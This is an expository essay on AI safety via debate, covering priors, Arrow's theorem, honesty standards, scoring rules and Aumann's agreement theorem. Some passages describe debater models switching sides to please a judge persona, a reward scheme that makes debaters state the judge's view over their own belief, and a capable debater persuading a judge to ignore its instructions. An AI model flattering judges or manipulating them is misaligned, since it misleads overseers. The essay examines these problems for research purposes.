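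Theo Kuipers offers the safest reply, which is to draw only a comparative conclusion. If steel is a better explanation than retraining, one may infer that it is closer to the truth, but not that it is true. A debate verdict is also comparative, so it would be a mistake to conclude from Alice's win that the steel was the cause.

Van Fraassen's other main objection is aimed at people who give the best explanation a bonus on top of what Bayes' rule gives it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the improvement will last another month. If it does, Bayes' rule will make her 60% confident in the steel, but she plans to add 10 points because steel explains the improvement best. A bookmaker who knows her plan can exploit it with a ticket that pays $100 if the steel was responsible:

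1. Today the bookmaker buys the ticket from Alice for $60, on the understanding that the sale is void if the improvement does not last. By her present probabilities this is a fair price.
2. If the improvement lasts, Alice is 70% confident and buys the ticket back for $70. She has lost $10, whether or not the steel was responsible.
3. Today the bookmaker also offers her an even bet, in which she wins $5 if the improvement lasts and loses $5 if it does not. She thinks this is fair too.

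Alice loses $5 whatever happens. According to this argument, defenders of the bonus have a rule that either agrees with Bayes' rule and adds nothing to it, or disagrees with it and exposes them to a sure loss.

Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms answered that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. Igor Douven has argued that some rules with an explanatory bonus offer such a gain, because they give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule does. Douven also found that experimental participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations were more accurate on a standard scoring rule. This is a serious reply, but it depends on good explanations tending to be true in the setting in question. A judge could check that only against similar past cases, and Alice and Bob may disagree about which cases are similar.

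Lipton avoids the bookmaker problem by having people use explanatory considerations to choose their priors and, where necessary, their likelihoods, and then follow Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this gives little guidance. Someone who cares nothing for explanation might already give the best explanation a higher prior than someone who values explanation does, and it is unclear which of them should change. Jonathan Weisberg has suggested using explanatory considerations to choose the right way to divide up the possibilities before applying the principle of indifference, but admits that the proposal is incomplete because it does not settle how much weight each division should get. Lipton's approach is still better for debate. It avoids double-counting explanatory virtues already credited through the evidence, and it puts the remaining disagreement in the prior, where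 the judge can see it.

### Kuhn on weighing virtues differently

Debaters who accept the same criteria for a good explanation can still disagree about how much each one matters. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn thought scientists who share these criteria can apply them differently without being irrational.

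Criteria for choosing between theories, such as simplicity and accuracy, are imprecise. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions and Ptolemy needed two, so in that sense Copernicus's theory was simpler. But calculating a planet's position on a given night, which was astronomers' job, took about as much work in either system. Accuracy can be just as ambiguous. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

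The other reason is that the criteria conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. Ptolemy's theory, unlike Copernicus's, fitted the accepted physics of falling stones and moving clouds. An astronomer who cared most about consistency had good reason to stay with Ptolemy, while one who cared most about simplicity had some reason to switch. Kuhn concluded that no single rule for combining the criteria binds everyone.

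### Arrow's theorem and the majority cycle

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) asks whether the trouble is worse than Kuhn thought. It treats each virtue as a voter that ranks the competing theories, and applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The following example ranks three explanations of the factory's improvement by three virtues, with invented scores out of 10 in brackets.

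| | Fit | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1st (9) | 3rd (3) | 2nd (6) |
| Retraining | 2nd (6) | 1st (8) | 3rd (2) |
| Dry weather | 3rd (2) | 2nd (5) | 1st (8) |

Setting the scores aside for now, we can compare the explanations in pairs and prefer the one that is better on most of the virtues. Steel beats retraining on fit and scope, retraining beats dry weather on fit and simplicity, and dry weather beats steel on simplicity and scope. Each explanation loses to one of the others, so none is best by this rule.

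If a judge holds debates between two explanations at a time, and the winner of the first debate faces the remaining explanation, the order of the debates decides the result. Whichever of the three explanations (steel, retraining or dry weather) is left out of the first debate wins the second.

Arrow proved that this is not just a fault of majority voting. In Okasha's version, a rule takes the rankings by each virtue and produces one overall ranking, and it should meet four conditions:

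- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an answer however the virtues rank the theories.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every virtue ranks one theory above another, so does the rule.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how the virtues rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no virtue is so powerful that a theory ranked higher on it always ranks higher overall.

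With three or more theories and a finite number of virtues, no rule meets all four conditions. The table shows the main idea of the proof. Fit and simplicity rank retraining above dry weather, while scope ranks dry weather above retraining. Suppose the rule ranks retraining above dry weather. If it also ranks steel above dry weather, it follows fit alone against the other two virtues. If it does not, it must rank retraining above steel, and so it follows simplicity alone against the other two. If the rule does not rank retraining above dry weather, scope alone has blocked the other two. Under any rule, then, a single virtue overrides or blocks the others on at least one pair. By independence, the same result holds whenever the virtues rank that pair as they do here. The full proof uses further rankings, which unrestricted domain allows, to show that some virtue must prevail on every pair,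 making it a dictator.

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories, there are none.

### Ways round the theorem

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule for choosing between theories handle every combination of rankings on criteria such as fit and simplicity. A rule does not need to handle combinations that could never occur. New data can change which theory fits best, but not which is simpler, because simplicity depends only on the theories themselves. In a small model with seven theories and two criteria, unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations, while at most 511 could occur.

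Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but replies that Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings. It was still an open mathematical question whether the result holds when simplicity is fixed and fit can vary. John Weymark had partly answered it, finding that with two criteria and no ties, some rule meets the other conditions, but any three theories include at least one pair that a single criterion always decides.

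Morreau's point does little to help a judge with one question, because a single set of rankings is enough to produce a majority cycle. Another of Morreau's results is more relevant to a developer who wants one way of judging thousands of debates. Suppose a rule must treat any two pairs of theories alike when the virtues rank them alike. If the theories are varied enough, no such rule satisfies both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, even with simplicity fixed. Morreau shows that this variety exists in the small model but leaves open whether it exists in real science.

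Okasha prefers to solve the problem by using more information than rankings. Amartya Sen had shown that Arrow's result for voters no longer holds if one can compare how much different people gain and lose. For theories, this means comparing a gain in simplicity with a loss of fit. Adding the scores in the table gives steel 18 (9 + 3 + 6), retraining 16 and dry weather 15, which removes the cycle. But if simplicity counts double, retraining wins with 24, and if scope counts triple, dry weather wins with 31. Okasha acknowledges that avoiding Arrow's result this way brings back Kuhn's problem of too many rules.

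Qualitative grades also avoid the impossibility. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists grade each theory on each criterion, from "excellent" down to "poor", and compares the theories' median grades. In the paper's example, Ptolemy's theory beats Copernicus's when accuracy, consistency and simplicity count equally, but loses when simplicity counts double. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also uses grades to avoid the impossibility.

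Bayes' rule itself combines scores by ranking theories by prior times likelihood. Okasha shows that it avoids Arrow's result because it uses the actual probabilities, not just their order. It also fixes the trade-off between prior and likelihood, whereas Kuhn's scientists had no fixed trade-off. If an explanation fits the evidence four times as well as its rival, its prior can be as low as a quarter of the rival's before it stops ranking higher. But Jacob Stegenga has objected that Kuhn's virtues do not appear in this account, and that simplicity and fruitfulness plausibly help to determine the prior. Okasha agrees that they are probably relevant to it. Bayes' rule does not determine how to combine them into a prior, so two debaters can both follow it and still weigh simplicity against background knowledge differently.

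### How people and language models weigh explanations

Experiments show that neither people nor AI models reliably weigh rival explanations well. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), Sun and Saparov generated reasoning puzzles with many valid answers and tested whether language models found simple, correct ones. The models managed easy cases but struggled to produce good hypotheses in complicated ones, even after training on problems with checkable answers.

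The factory case calls for reasoning called explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less probable. With Alice's numbers, the probability that the retraining helped is 45%, and learning that the steel helped would lower it to 31%. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested people and four language models on problems with two possible causes of one effect. GPT-4o and Claude reasoned this way, but Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. All four models are now old, but the result shows that AI judges can treat competing causes differently even when they see the same facts.

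*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models have belief biases like those of people, both when they look for explanations and when they reason deductively. Judges are right to rely somewhat on background beliefs, because these belong in the prior, but judges who also let them affect their judgment of an argument's logic count them twice.

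*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) asked 120 people to choose which of two hypotheses better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. It reports that the effort people put into these choices aligns with the effort of reasoning models. It also cites earlier work in which explicit criteria for a good explanation improved models' evaluations, which suggests giving AI judges a list of explanatory virtues to assess one by one. However, a list would not tell them how much weight to give each virtue. None of these experiments measured how judges in a debate trade one virtue against another. Judges can also be swayed by presentation, which is not an explanatory virtue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied detective-story debates with 369 participants and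 found that presentation alone moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points on the same evidence.

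## What an honest debater should say when the answer depends on the prior

AI debate works only if honest debaters win, so anyone who trains debaters on disputes over priors has to decide what counts as honesty in those disputes. In the drug example, Alice gives a 31% chance of approval and Bob gives 80%, and neither can point to a mistake the other has made. Whether each is being honest depends on which of several standards we apply.

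### Four standards of honesty

| Standard | Honest answer about the drug | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the world | 100% if regulators approve, 0% if they do not | Being right, including by luck |
| The debater's own credence | 31% from Alice, 80% from Bob | Sincerity |
| The judge's view after ideal reflection | 31%, 80% or something between, depending on the judge | Predicting the judge's considered opinion |
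| A conditional answer | 31% from a prior of 10%, 80% from a prior of 50% | Correct likelihoods and arithmetic |

Irving and colleagues come close to the first standard when they have the judge look for "the most true, useful information", and experiments that count correct verdicts use it too. It suits sums and questions about a story, but it can reward luck in forecasts. If regulators approve the drug, 80% will have been closer to the truth than 31%, and 100% closer still, so a debater who guesses boldly beats one who weighs the trial properly. The judge also can't apply this standard on the day of the debate, because regulators have not decided yet.

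If honesty has its ordinary meaning of saying what one believes, Alice should say 31% and Bob 80%, and Bob would be dishonest if he said 95% to sound confident. But the judge cannot look inside the debaters to check what they believe, and a sincere number may come from a poor prior. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, points out that a neural network trained on old cases and applied to new ones relies on a "somewhat strange prior", which depends on technical details of the training. Two networks trained on the same drug approvals could therefore sincerely answer 31% and 80% about a new mechanism, for reasons a pharmacologist would not recognise. Christiano suggests having people forecast a random sample of the new cases and training a network to imitate them, so that human beliefs determine how it generalises from old cases to new ones.

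One could go further and count an answer as honest if it is what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection. Formal debate protocols measure honesty against a judgment oracle, which is a simpler stand-in for that reflection. *AI safety via market making*, a proposal based on debate, describes a way to estimate what the judge would conclude. One model predicts what a person will end up thinking about a question. A second model writes whatever would move the person furthest from that prediction, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. For the drug, the honest answer is 31% if the judge would still start from all candidates after reflection, 80% if the judge would switch to the mechanism class, and 63% if the judge would give the two classes equal weight. The honest answer could therefore differ between two thoughtful judges. A commenter on the proposal warned that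 a person's view may stop changing without being correct.

A conditional answer avoids choosing a prior. Alice and Bob could both give the two figures in the table and add that the verdict changes at a prior of 20%. The judge can check all of this, and if one debater leaves out an inconvenient prior, the other can add it. But the judge still does not know whether to expect approval. Two debaters who give the same conditional answer also tie, and answers that cover a range of priors need their own scoring rules.

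Bob can be both sincere and conditional by saying that he puts the probability at 80%, but that someone who starts with a prior of 10% should put it at 31%. This seems the best answer in a dispute over priors, because the judge learns what Bob believes and which assumption his belief depends on. Whether a trained debater would give this answer depends on the reward.

### Rewarding agreement with the judge

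Suppose each debater states a probability and the judge declares the winner to be whoever is closer to the judge's own posterior, *j*. If both debaters know *j*, the best strategy is easy to find:

1. A debater who states *j* is at distance zero and cannot lose.
2. A debater who states any other number loses to an opponent who states *j*.
3. Both debaters therefore do best by stating *j*.

If both debaters are equally unsure of *j*, each should state the median of its possible values, whatever their own credences. An opponent who goes higher loses whenever *j* is below the median, and one who goes lower loses whenever *j* is above it. Suppose both debaters think the judge has a 70% chance of starting from 10% and a 30% chance of starting from 50%. Both should say 31%, even if both privately believe 80%.

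This can make the better forecaster lose. Suppose regulators eventually approve 80 of every 100 drugs with this mechanism and these trial results. A debater who says 80% each time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 31% has a worse score of 0.40. But if the judge starts at 10%, the debater who says 80% loses all 100 debates. Bob could try to persuade the judge to start at 50%, and if he has evidence for that, debate is working as intended. When the crux is irreducible, he has no such evidence, so to win he must rely on rhetoric or give the judge's number, 31%.

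The same problem occurs in workplaces. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when firms evaluate performance subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a more accurate one. If nobody will learn the true number, the boss can only pay the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The employee then has a reason to spend time finding out what the boss thinks.

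A boss who wants honest reports from workers should hide his own estimate until the last possible moment. A judge can do the same in a single debate, but over thousands of training debates, the debaters could infer the judge's priors from the verdicts. Prendergast also found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The equivalent for a developer would be to leave disputes over priors out of the training reward.

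### Paying debaters by the outcome

Competition between debaters does not cause the problem, because even a zero-sum contest can reward honest probabilities. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) designed payments for rival forecasters that depend on whether the event happens and on how each forecaster's score compares with the average of the others' scores. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* explains that this rule is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting honestly, and that the payments can add up to zero.

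Under the Brier score, each of the two debaters would receive the opponent's score minus their own. If regulators approve the drug, Bob gains 0.44 from Alice, and if they don't, Alice gains 0.54 from Bob. Neither can change the other's score, so each does best by reporting their real probability, which minimises their own expected score. Each expects, based on their own probability, to gain the square of the gap between their two probabilities, (0.80 − 0.31)², or about 0.24. Their disagreement over priors becomes a bet that both are glad to take, and after enough similar drugs their total winnings will show whose prior was better.

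The reward has to depend on the margin of victory. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. For example, suppose two debaters both believe a drug has an 80% chance of approval, and the one with the better Brier score takes the whole prize. If one says 80%, the other can say 81% and expect an 80% chance of winning, because 81% scores better if regulators approve the drug.

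Rewarding debaters by outcome also works only if the outcome becomes known. A developer can wait a year for a decision on a drug, though that is slow feedback for training. If a question will never be settled, the developer can only compare an answer with somebody's opinion.

### A model in which the judge has the right prior

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, pay debaters for being close to the judge in a mathematical model of debate, where doing so is much less harmful. The version they study most closely goes as follows:

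1. Nature draws a world from a probability distribution π and shows it to both debaters.
2. The debaters state answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time.
3. They take turns revealing features of the world, as the debaters in the digit experiment revealed pixels.
4. The judge, who knows π, updates on these features by Bayes' rule and reaches a final estimate $\hat f$.
5. The first debater receives $\lvert \hat f - a_2 \rvert - \lvert \hat f - a_1 \rvert$, and the second receives the negative of this.

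A separate function, τ, measures how far an answer is from the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to a winning answer at distance zero. They prove that this happens when either debater has time to reveal every feature the answer depends on. The judge then knows the answer, and the prior no longer matters.

The drug dispute is closer to another version of the model, in which each feature is independent evidence that only makes the answer more or less probable. Both debaters then have a single best answer, whose log-odds are

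$$p_0 + \mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N - \mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N$$

Here $p_0$ is the judge's prior log-odds, and $\mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N$ and $\mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N$ are the total strengths of the *N* best arguments for and against the claim, respectively. If the trial is the only evidence, the best answer is 31% or 80%, depending on the judge's prior.

In the model, telling the judge what the judge would think is also good forecasting, because the judge's prior is the distribution that nature used. That assumption removes the dispute between Alice and Bob. It also affects τ, the measure of truth, because the true answer in this version is a probability that combines the prior log-odds with all the evidence, revealed or not. With different priors, Alice and Bob would disagree about what τ measures even after every fact had come out.

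Kovařík and Carey acknowledge the limitation and suggest that later work study judges whose prior differs from π. When the evidence is independent, the prior doesn't change which arguments are strongest, so prior odds that are nine times too low lead to final odds that are nine times too low.

If reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This proposed warning sign is useful, but it would not catch a bad prior, because with independent evidence the order makes no difference, whatever prior the judge has.

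### The 2020 exchange on judging

A developer who uses human judges has to tell them how to decide. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked for an instruction that would make honesty the best strategy for fully trained debaters, give useful feedback to debaters still learning, and be one a person would actually follow.

Demski argued that telling the judge to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true fails both early and late in training. Early on, a debater can make a good argument, or catch its opponent in a lie, and still lose because the judge favours the other answer. Bob would lose this way with a judge who starts at 10%, since the trial raises the judge's probability only to 31%. Late in training, if one debater chooses its answer first, the judge develops a prior about the speakers, expecting that debater to be right and discounting the other's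 objections.

Demski also considered a rule under which a debater loses if it is the first to say something the judge recognises as false. But a debater can then avoid risk by explaining nothing. For example, if asked to add a long list of numbers, it could state a total and refuse to break the sum into parts that an opponent might attack.

Christiano answered with a rule based on the time remaining. As in OpenAI's 2019 rules, a challenge narrows the debate to the disputed statement. If there is time for a challenge and nobody makes one, the judge assumes the debater could have defended the statement. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. Short debates therefore "ground out with the judge's priors", and "I don't know but I suspect X" can be a better answer than "definitely X".

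More time would not help Alice and Bob, because the judge would still have to guess which reference class to start from. But Christiano's preference for a hedged answer helps, because a judge who is unsure about the class can favour a debater who admits that the choice is uncertain over one who insists on 80%.

Vanessa Kosoy defended the honest judge and suggested training the system on human debates first, to make up for poor early feedback. In one version of Kosoy's proposal, the judge gives each answer a probability, and each debater's reward is the probability of their own answer minus that of their opponent's. The debater arguing against approval gains 0.38 if the judge's prior is 10% but loses 0.60 if it is 50%. The reward is no longer all or nothing, but whether it is positive or negative still depends on the judge's prior.

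Kosoy had in mind yes-or-no questions on which each debater has a fixed side. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problems with an honest judge, though it no longer makes sense to ask whether both debaters would choose the truth. Fixed sides stop a debater from switching to the judge's answer, but if both debaters believe the same thing, one of them has to argue against it.

A follow-up proposal, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, gives a debater one point for an argument that seems to defeat the previous one decisively, and takes two points from the opponent. If the judge finds neither reference class decisive, nobody scores, which is fair when the crux is irreducible. But judges may not follow these rules. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that a very capable debater could persuade a judge to ignore the instructions by offering something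 more valuable than an answer. The debater could use the same tactic to make a judge ignore an instruction to set aside their own prior.

### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when they have their own view and a hint about the judge's. They used questions with no agreed answer, so a model could lie only by arguing against its own belief. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

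They started with 300 questions and four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To measure beliefs, they asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer, and then reworded the question. They dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

Before some debates in one study, models were told about the judge they had to convince and asked which side they wanted to defend. Each judge's persona was written to conflict with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the persona would favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. They also switched when they had to convince the judge without an opponent. Claude and Gemini switched more often in that setting than in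 debate, and the two OpenAI models switched less often.

Debaters have an incentive to agree with the judge, so this result is expected, and it occurred without any training on the judge's verdicts. It is weaker evidence that the models tend to deceive, because they were told that their goal was to convince the judge, so a model may have treated its choice of side as a move in a game.

The persona existed only in the debaters' instructions. The real judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to remain objective. Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words each time. In some debates both spoke at once in each round, and in others they took turns, so the second debater saw the first one's argument before replying. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings, which is the warning sign Kovařík and Carey describe.

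All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues measured this with chess-style Elo ratings, scoring each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and debates in which it argued against it. They take the result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal. One question was whether a courtroom judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go. A model that argues against the bribe is probably sincere, but it also has the easier side, because almost any debate judge will agree. Having each model argue both sides corrects for differences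 in skill between models, but it doesn't remove the advantage of arguing the side the judge already favors.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Whatever the cause, a judge should not treat a well-made argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

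We can learn less from the experiment about a dispute like Alice and Bob's, because it measured which side a model took, not how confident the model was. A model that predicts approval five times out of five might put the probability at 55% or at 95%. So the results do not show whether a debater who believes 80% would report 31% to please a judge. They also cannot show whether sincere debaters are better calibrated, because moral dilemmas have no outcomes to check estimates against. To separate sincerity from agreement with the judge, researchers would also need to know what the judge believed beforehand. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to AI judges and told those judges to decide using only the assigned belief and the arguments.

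## Whether copies of one model share a prior, and what follows from agreement theorems

In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model. If the copies share a prior and see the same evidence, but one argues from a prior of 10% and the other from 50%, the difference must come from something else, such as the sides they have to defend. Economists and computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, people who share a prior cannot disagree for long. Copies of one model seem to come closer than people do to meeting those conditions.

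### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must have equal posteriors for an event if they meet these conditions:

- They start from the same prior.
- Each updates it by Bayes' rule on their own information, which may differ from the other's.
- Each knows what the other would have learned in every possible situation, though not which situation is the real one.
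- Their posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

According to Aumann, two people meet the last condition if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other. Suppose both consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and the second gives it 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

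Another of Aumann's examples, adapted here to drugs, shows why common knowledge matters. Suppose a sealed file describes one of four drugs, each equally likely, and everyone knows that regulators approved drugs 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3. Alice learns whether the drug is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is drug 4. It is in fact drug 1, so Alice puts the probability of approval at 50% and Bob at 33%.

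Each can already work out the other's figure. Alice knows that the drug is 1 or 2, so Bob must have learned that it is not 4. Bob knows that Alice would say 50% whichever pair she had seen. But the figures are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the drug might be 3, and in that case Alice could not tell whether his figure was 33% or 100%. Saying the figures aloud ends the disagreement:

1. Alice says 50%. Bob learns nothing from this.
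2. Bob says 33%. Everyone now knows that the drug is not 4, because he would otherwise have said 100%.
3. Alice says 50% again. If she had seen the last pair, she would now know that the drug was 3 and would say 0%. Bob concludes that it is 1 or 2.
4. Bob says 50%.

They agree without having shown each other any evidence.

The proof is short. Let *E* be the event and *C* the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. Alice's information divides *C* into parts $C_1, C_2, \dots$, and her posterior must be the same number $q_A$ in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. So $P(E \cap C_j) = q_A P(C_j)$ for each part, and adding these up gives

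$$P(E \cap C) = q_A \, P(C), \quad \text{so} \quad q_A = P(E \mid C)$$

By the same reasoning, Bob's posterior is also $P(E \mid C)$, so the two are equal. This last step requires the common prior. If Alice and Bob have different priors, their posteriors are $P_A(E \mid C)$ and $P_B(E \mid C)$, which in the original drug dispute are 31% and 80%.

The theorem therefore cannot settle that dispute. Alice and Bob have no information left to exchange, and Aumann remarks that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense when they are in effect exchanging information, but not when the differences in their priors are "innate".

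### How long agreement takes

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that an exchange like the one about the four drugs always ends if the number of possibilities is finite, because each informative statement rules some out. It might still take far too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to prove that it often would, but proved the opposite. Two people with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

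$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For agreement within 5 percentage points with 90% probability, this is about 4,000 messages, leaving out a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much either person knows or how many states the world could be in. Two-bit messages are enough.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) sketches why large disagreements must end when two people with a shared prior keep exchanging estimates. Each person's estimate varies across the possible states of the world, and its variance under the shared prior measures how much information it reflects. If the two estimates are at least ε apart with probability at least δ, the next message raises the variance of the listener's estimate by at least δε². The variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

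Such a conversation would be very unlike an ordinary argument. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob has just said 5%. Once Alice has told Bob her figure, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. If she expects him to move only to 10% or 15%, they are not exchanging information as the theorem describes. Aaronson compares such gradual concessions to haggling.

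Aaronson's bound covers how many messages two people exchange before they agree with each other, not how accurate they are. He points out that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

### Four further assumptions

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found that Aumann's proof relies on more than a common prior and commonly known posteriors. It also needs both people to have common knowledge of four things:

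- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that each of them updates only on truths.

Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and constructs cases in which people with a common prior still disagree, even though their posteriors are common knowledge. In these cases both people share a prior, update correctly and learn only truths, but it is not common knowledge that they do.

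The four-drug example shows how this can happen. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that Alice is not listening and would repeat 50% whatever he said. He then learns nothing when she says 50% a second time, so he stays at 33%. Both are good Bayesians with the same prior, yet they can go on repeating their different figures indefinitely.

Lederman uses the result to defend uniqueness, the view that permissivists reject, against the objection that scientists and jurors still disagree after talking for years. The result also limits what a judge can infer from a debate, because two honest debaters may have the same priors even if they still differ after telling each other their final figures.

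### Two copies with identical weights

The case for a common prior is strongest for copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they assign the same probabilities to possible outputs when they receive the same input. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, calls this about as close to a common prior as a non-Bayesian system could come. Two different models don't meet this condition, even if they learned from the same text, because starting training from different random weights leads to different final weights.

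However, debaters receive different prompts, one with an instruction to argue for approval and the other with an instruction to argue against it. Aumann's theorem allows some differences between prompts. If one copy's prompt includes a safety report that the other's lacks, the copies have a common prior and different information. But being assigned a side gives a copy no information about the drug, so it would not change a Bayesian's probability of approval. If a copy's private estimate rises from 31% to 80% when the developer tells it to defend approval, then either its prior depends on the instruction or the copy is not updating by Bayes' rule.

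Wording causes the same problem. A Bayesian gives consistent answers when asked whether a claim is true and later whether its negation is false. Konigsberg notes that a language model may not, which is why Carro and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions in 2025. If the answer depends on the wording, it is unclear which answer reveals the prior. Two copies that read differently worded questions may then act as if they had different priors.

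To check how far this matters in a given case, a developer can ask each copy for its probability of approval, using several wordings, before assigning sides. The developer can then ask again after assigning sides, outside the debate and with no reward for persuading anyone. If all the answers are close to 31%, the copies share something close enough to a prior for practical purposes. If the answers range from 10% to 80%, there may be no single prior to share.

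### Whether a model's outputs are beliefs

Konigsberg thinks the deeper problem is that language models lack the kind of beliefs the theorem is about. In Aumann's framework, a belief is a probability that a person assigns to some state of the world and revises as evidence arrives. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned a probability of 0.7 to rain. When it appears to change its mind during a debate, it is computing a new output from a longer input. Konigsberg calls differences between such outputs "pseudo-disagreement" because they need not reflect evidence that only one side has.

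Researchers have found patterns inside language models that track whether statements are true. Konigsberg argues that these patterns need not be beliefs, since a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. Konigsberg also argues that training can separate what a model represents internally from what it writes.

Some evidence suggests that models hold stable positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the setting, a model's last answer matched its first. In a separate test, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's central conclusion. The opposed model changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% in ordinary debates. If models' answers depended only on the latest argument, they would have changed much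 more often.

But much of this firmness appears only after a model has given an answer. For two models with downloadable weights, Qian could read the probability of each answer option directly. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 45.9% before it had stated an answer, and 93.0% once its answer was part of the discussion it was reading. For Inkling, the other model, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. So a debater that defends a prior of 50% for ten rounds may be standing by its first statement rather than reporting a view it had before the debate.

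Konigsberg's argument is persuasive about copies. Two copies with the same prompt and weights have the same information, so any difference between their answers comes from chance in the sampling of words. But Konigsberg goes too far in extending the argument to different models and treating their disagreement as information only about the models. If only one model's training text covered failed drugs well, the difference between their forecasts partly reflects unshared evidence about the world.

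The theorem also does not require belief in any rich sense, because its proof uses only numbers that behave like conditional probabilities under one prior. If a model's stated probabilities stay the same under rewording and change by the right factor when evidence arrives, the mathematics applies to them. The instability of the model's answers is therefore a more serious obstacle than any lack of real belief.

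### What the debaters' disagreement reveals

Agreement theorems also assume common knowledge of honesty, as Aaronson confirms, but debaters have no reason to trust each other's figures. A debater that wants to win, or has an assigned side, may state a figure it does not believe. Two copies that would both privately say 31% can spend a whole debate defending 31% and 80%, so their disagreement is no sign that their priors differ.

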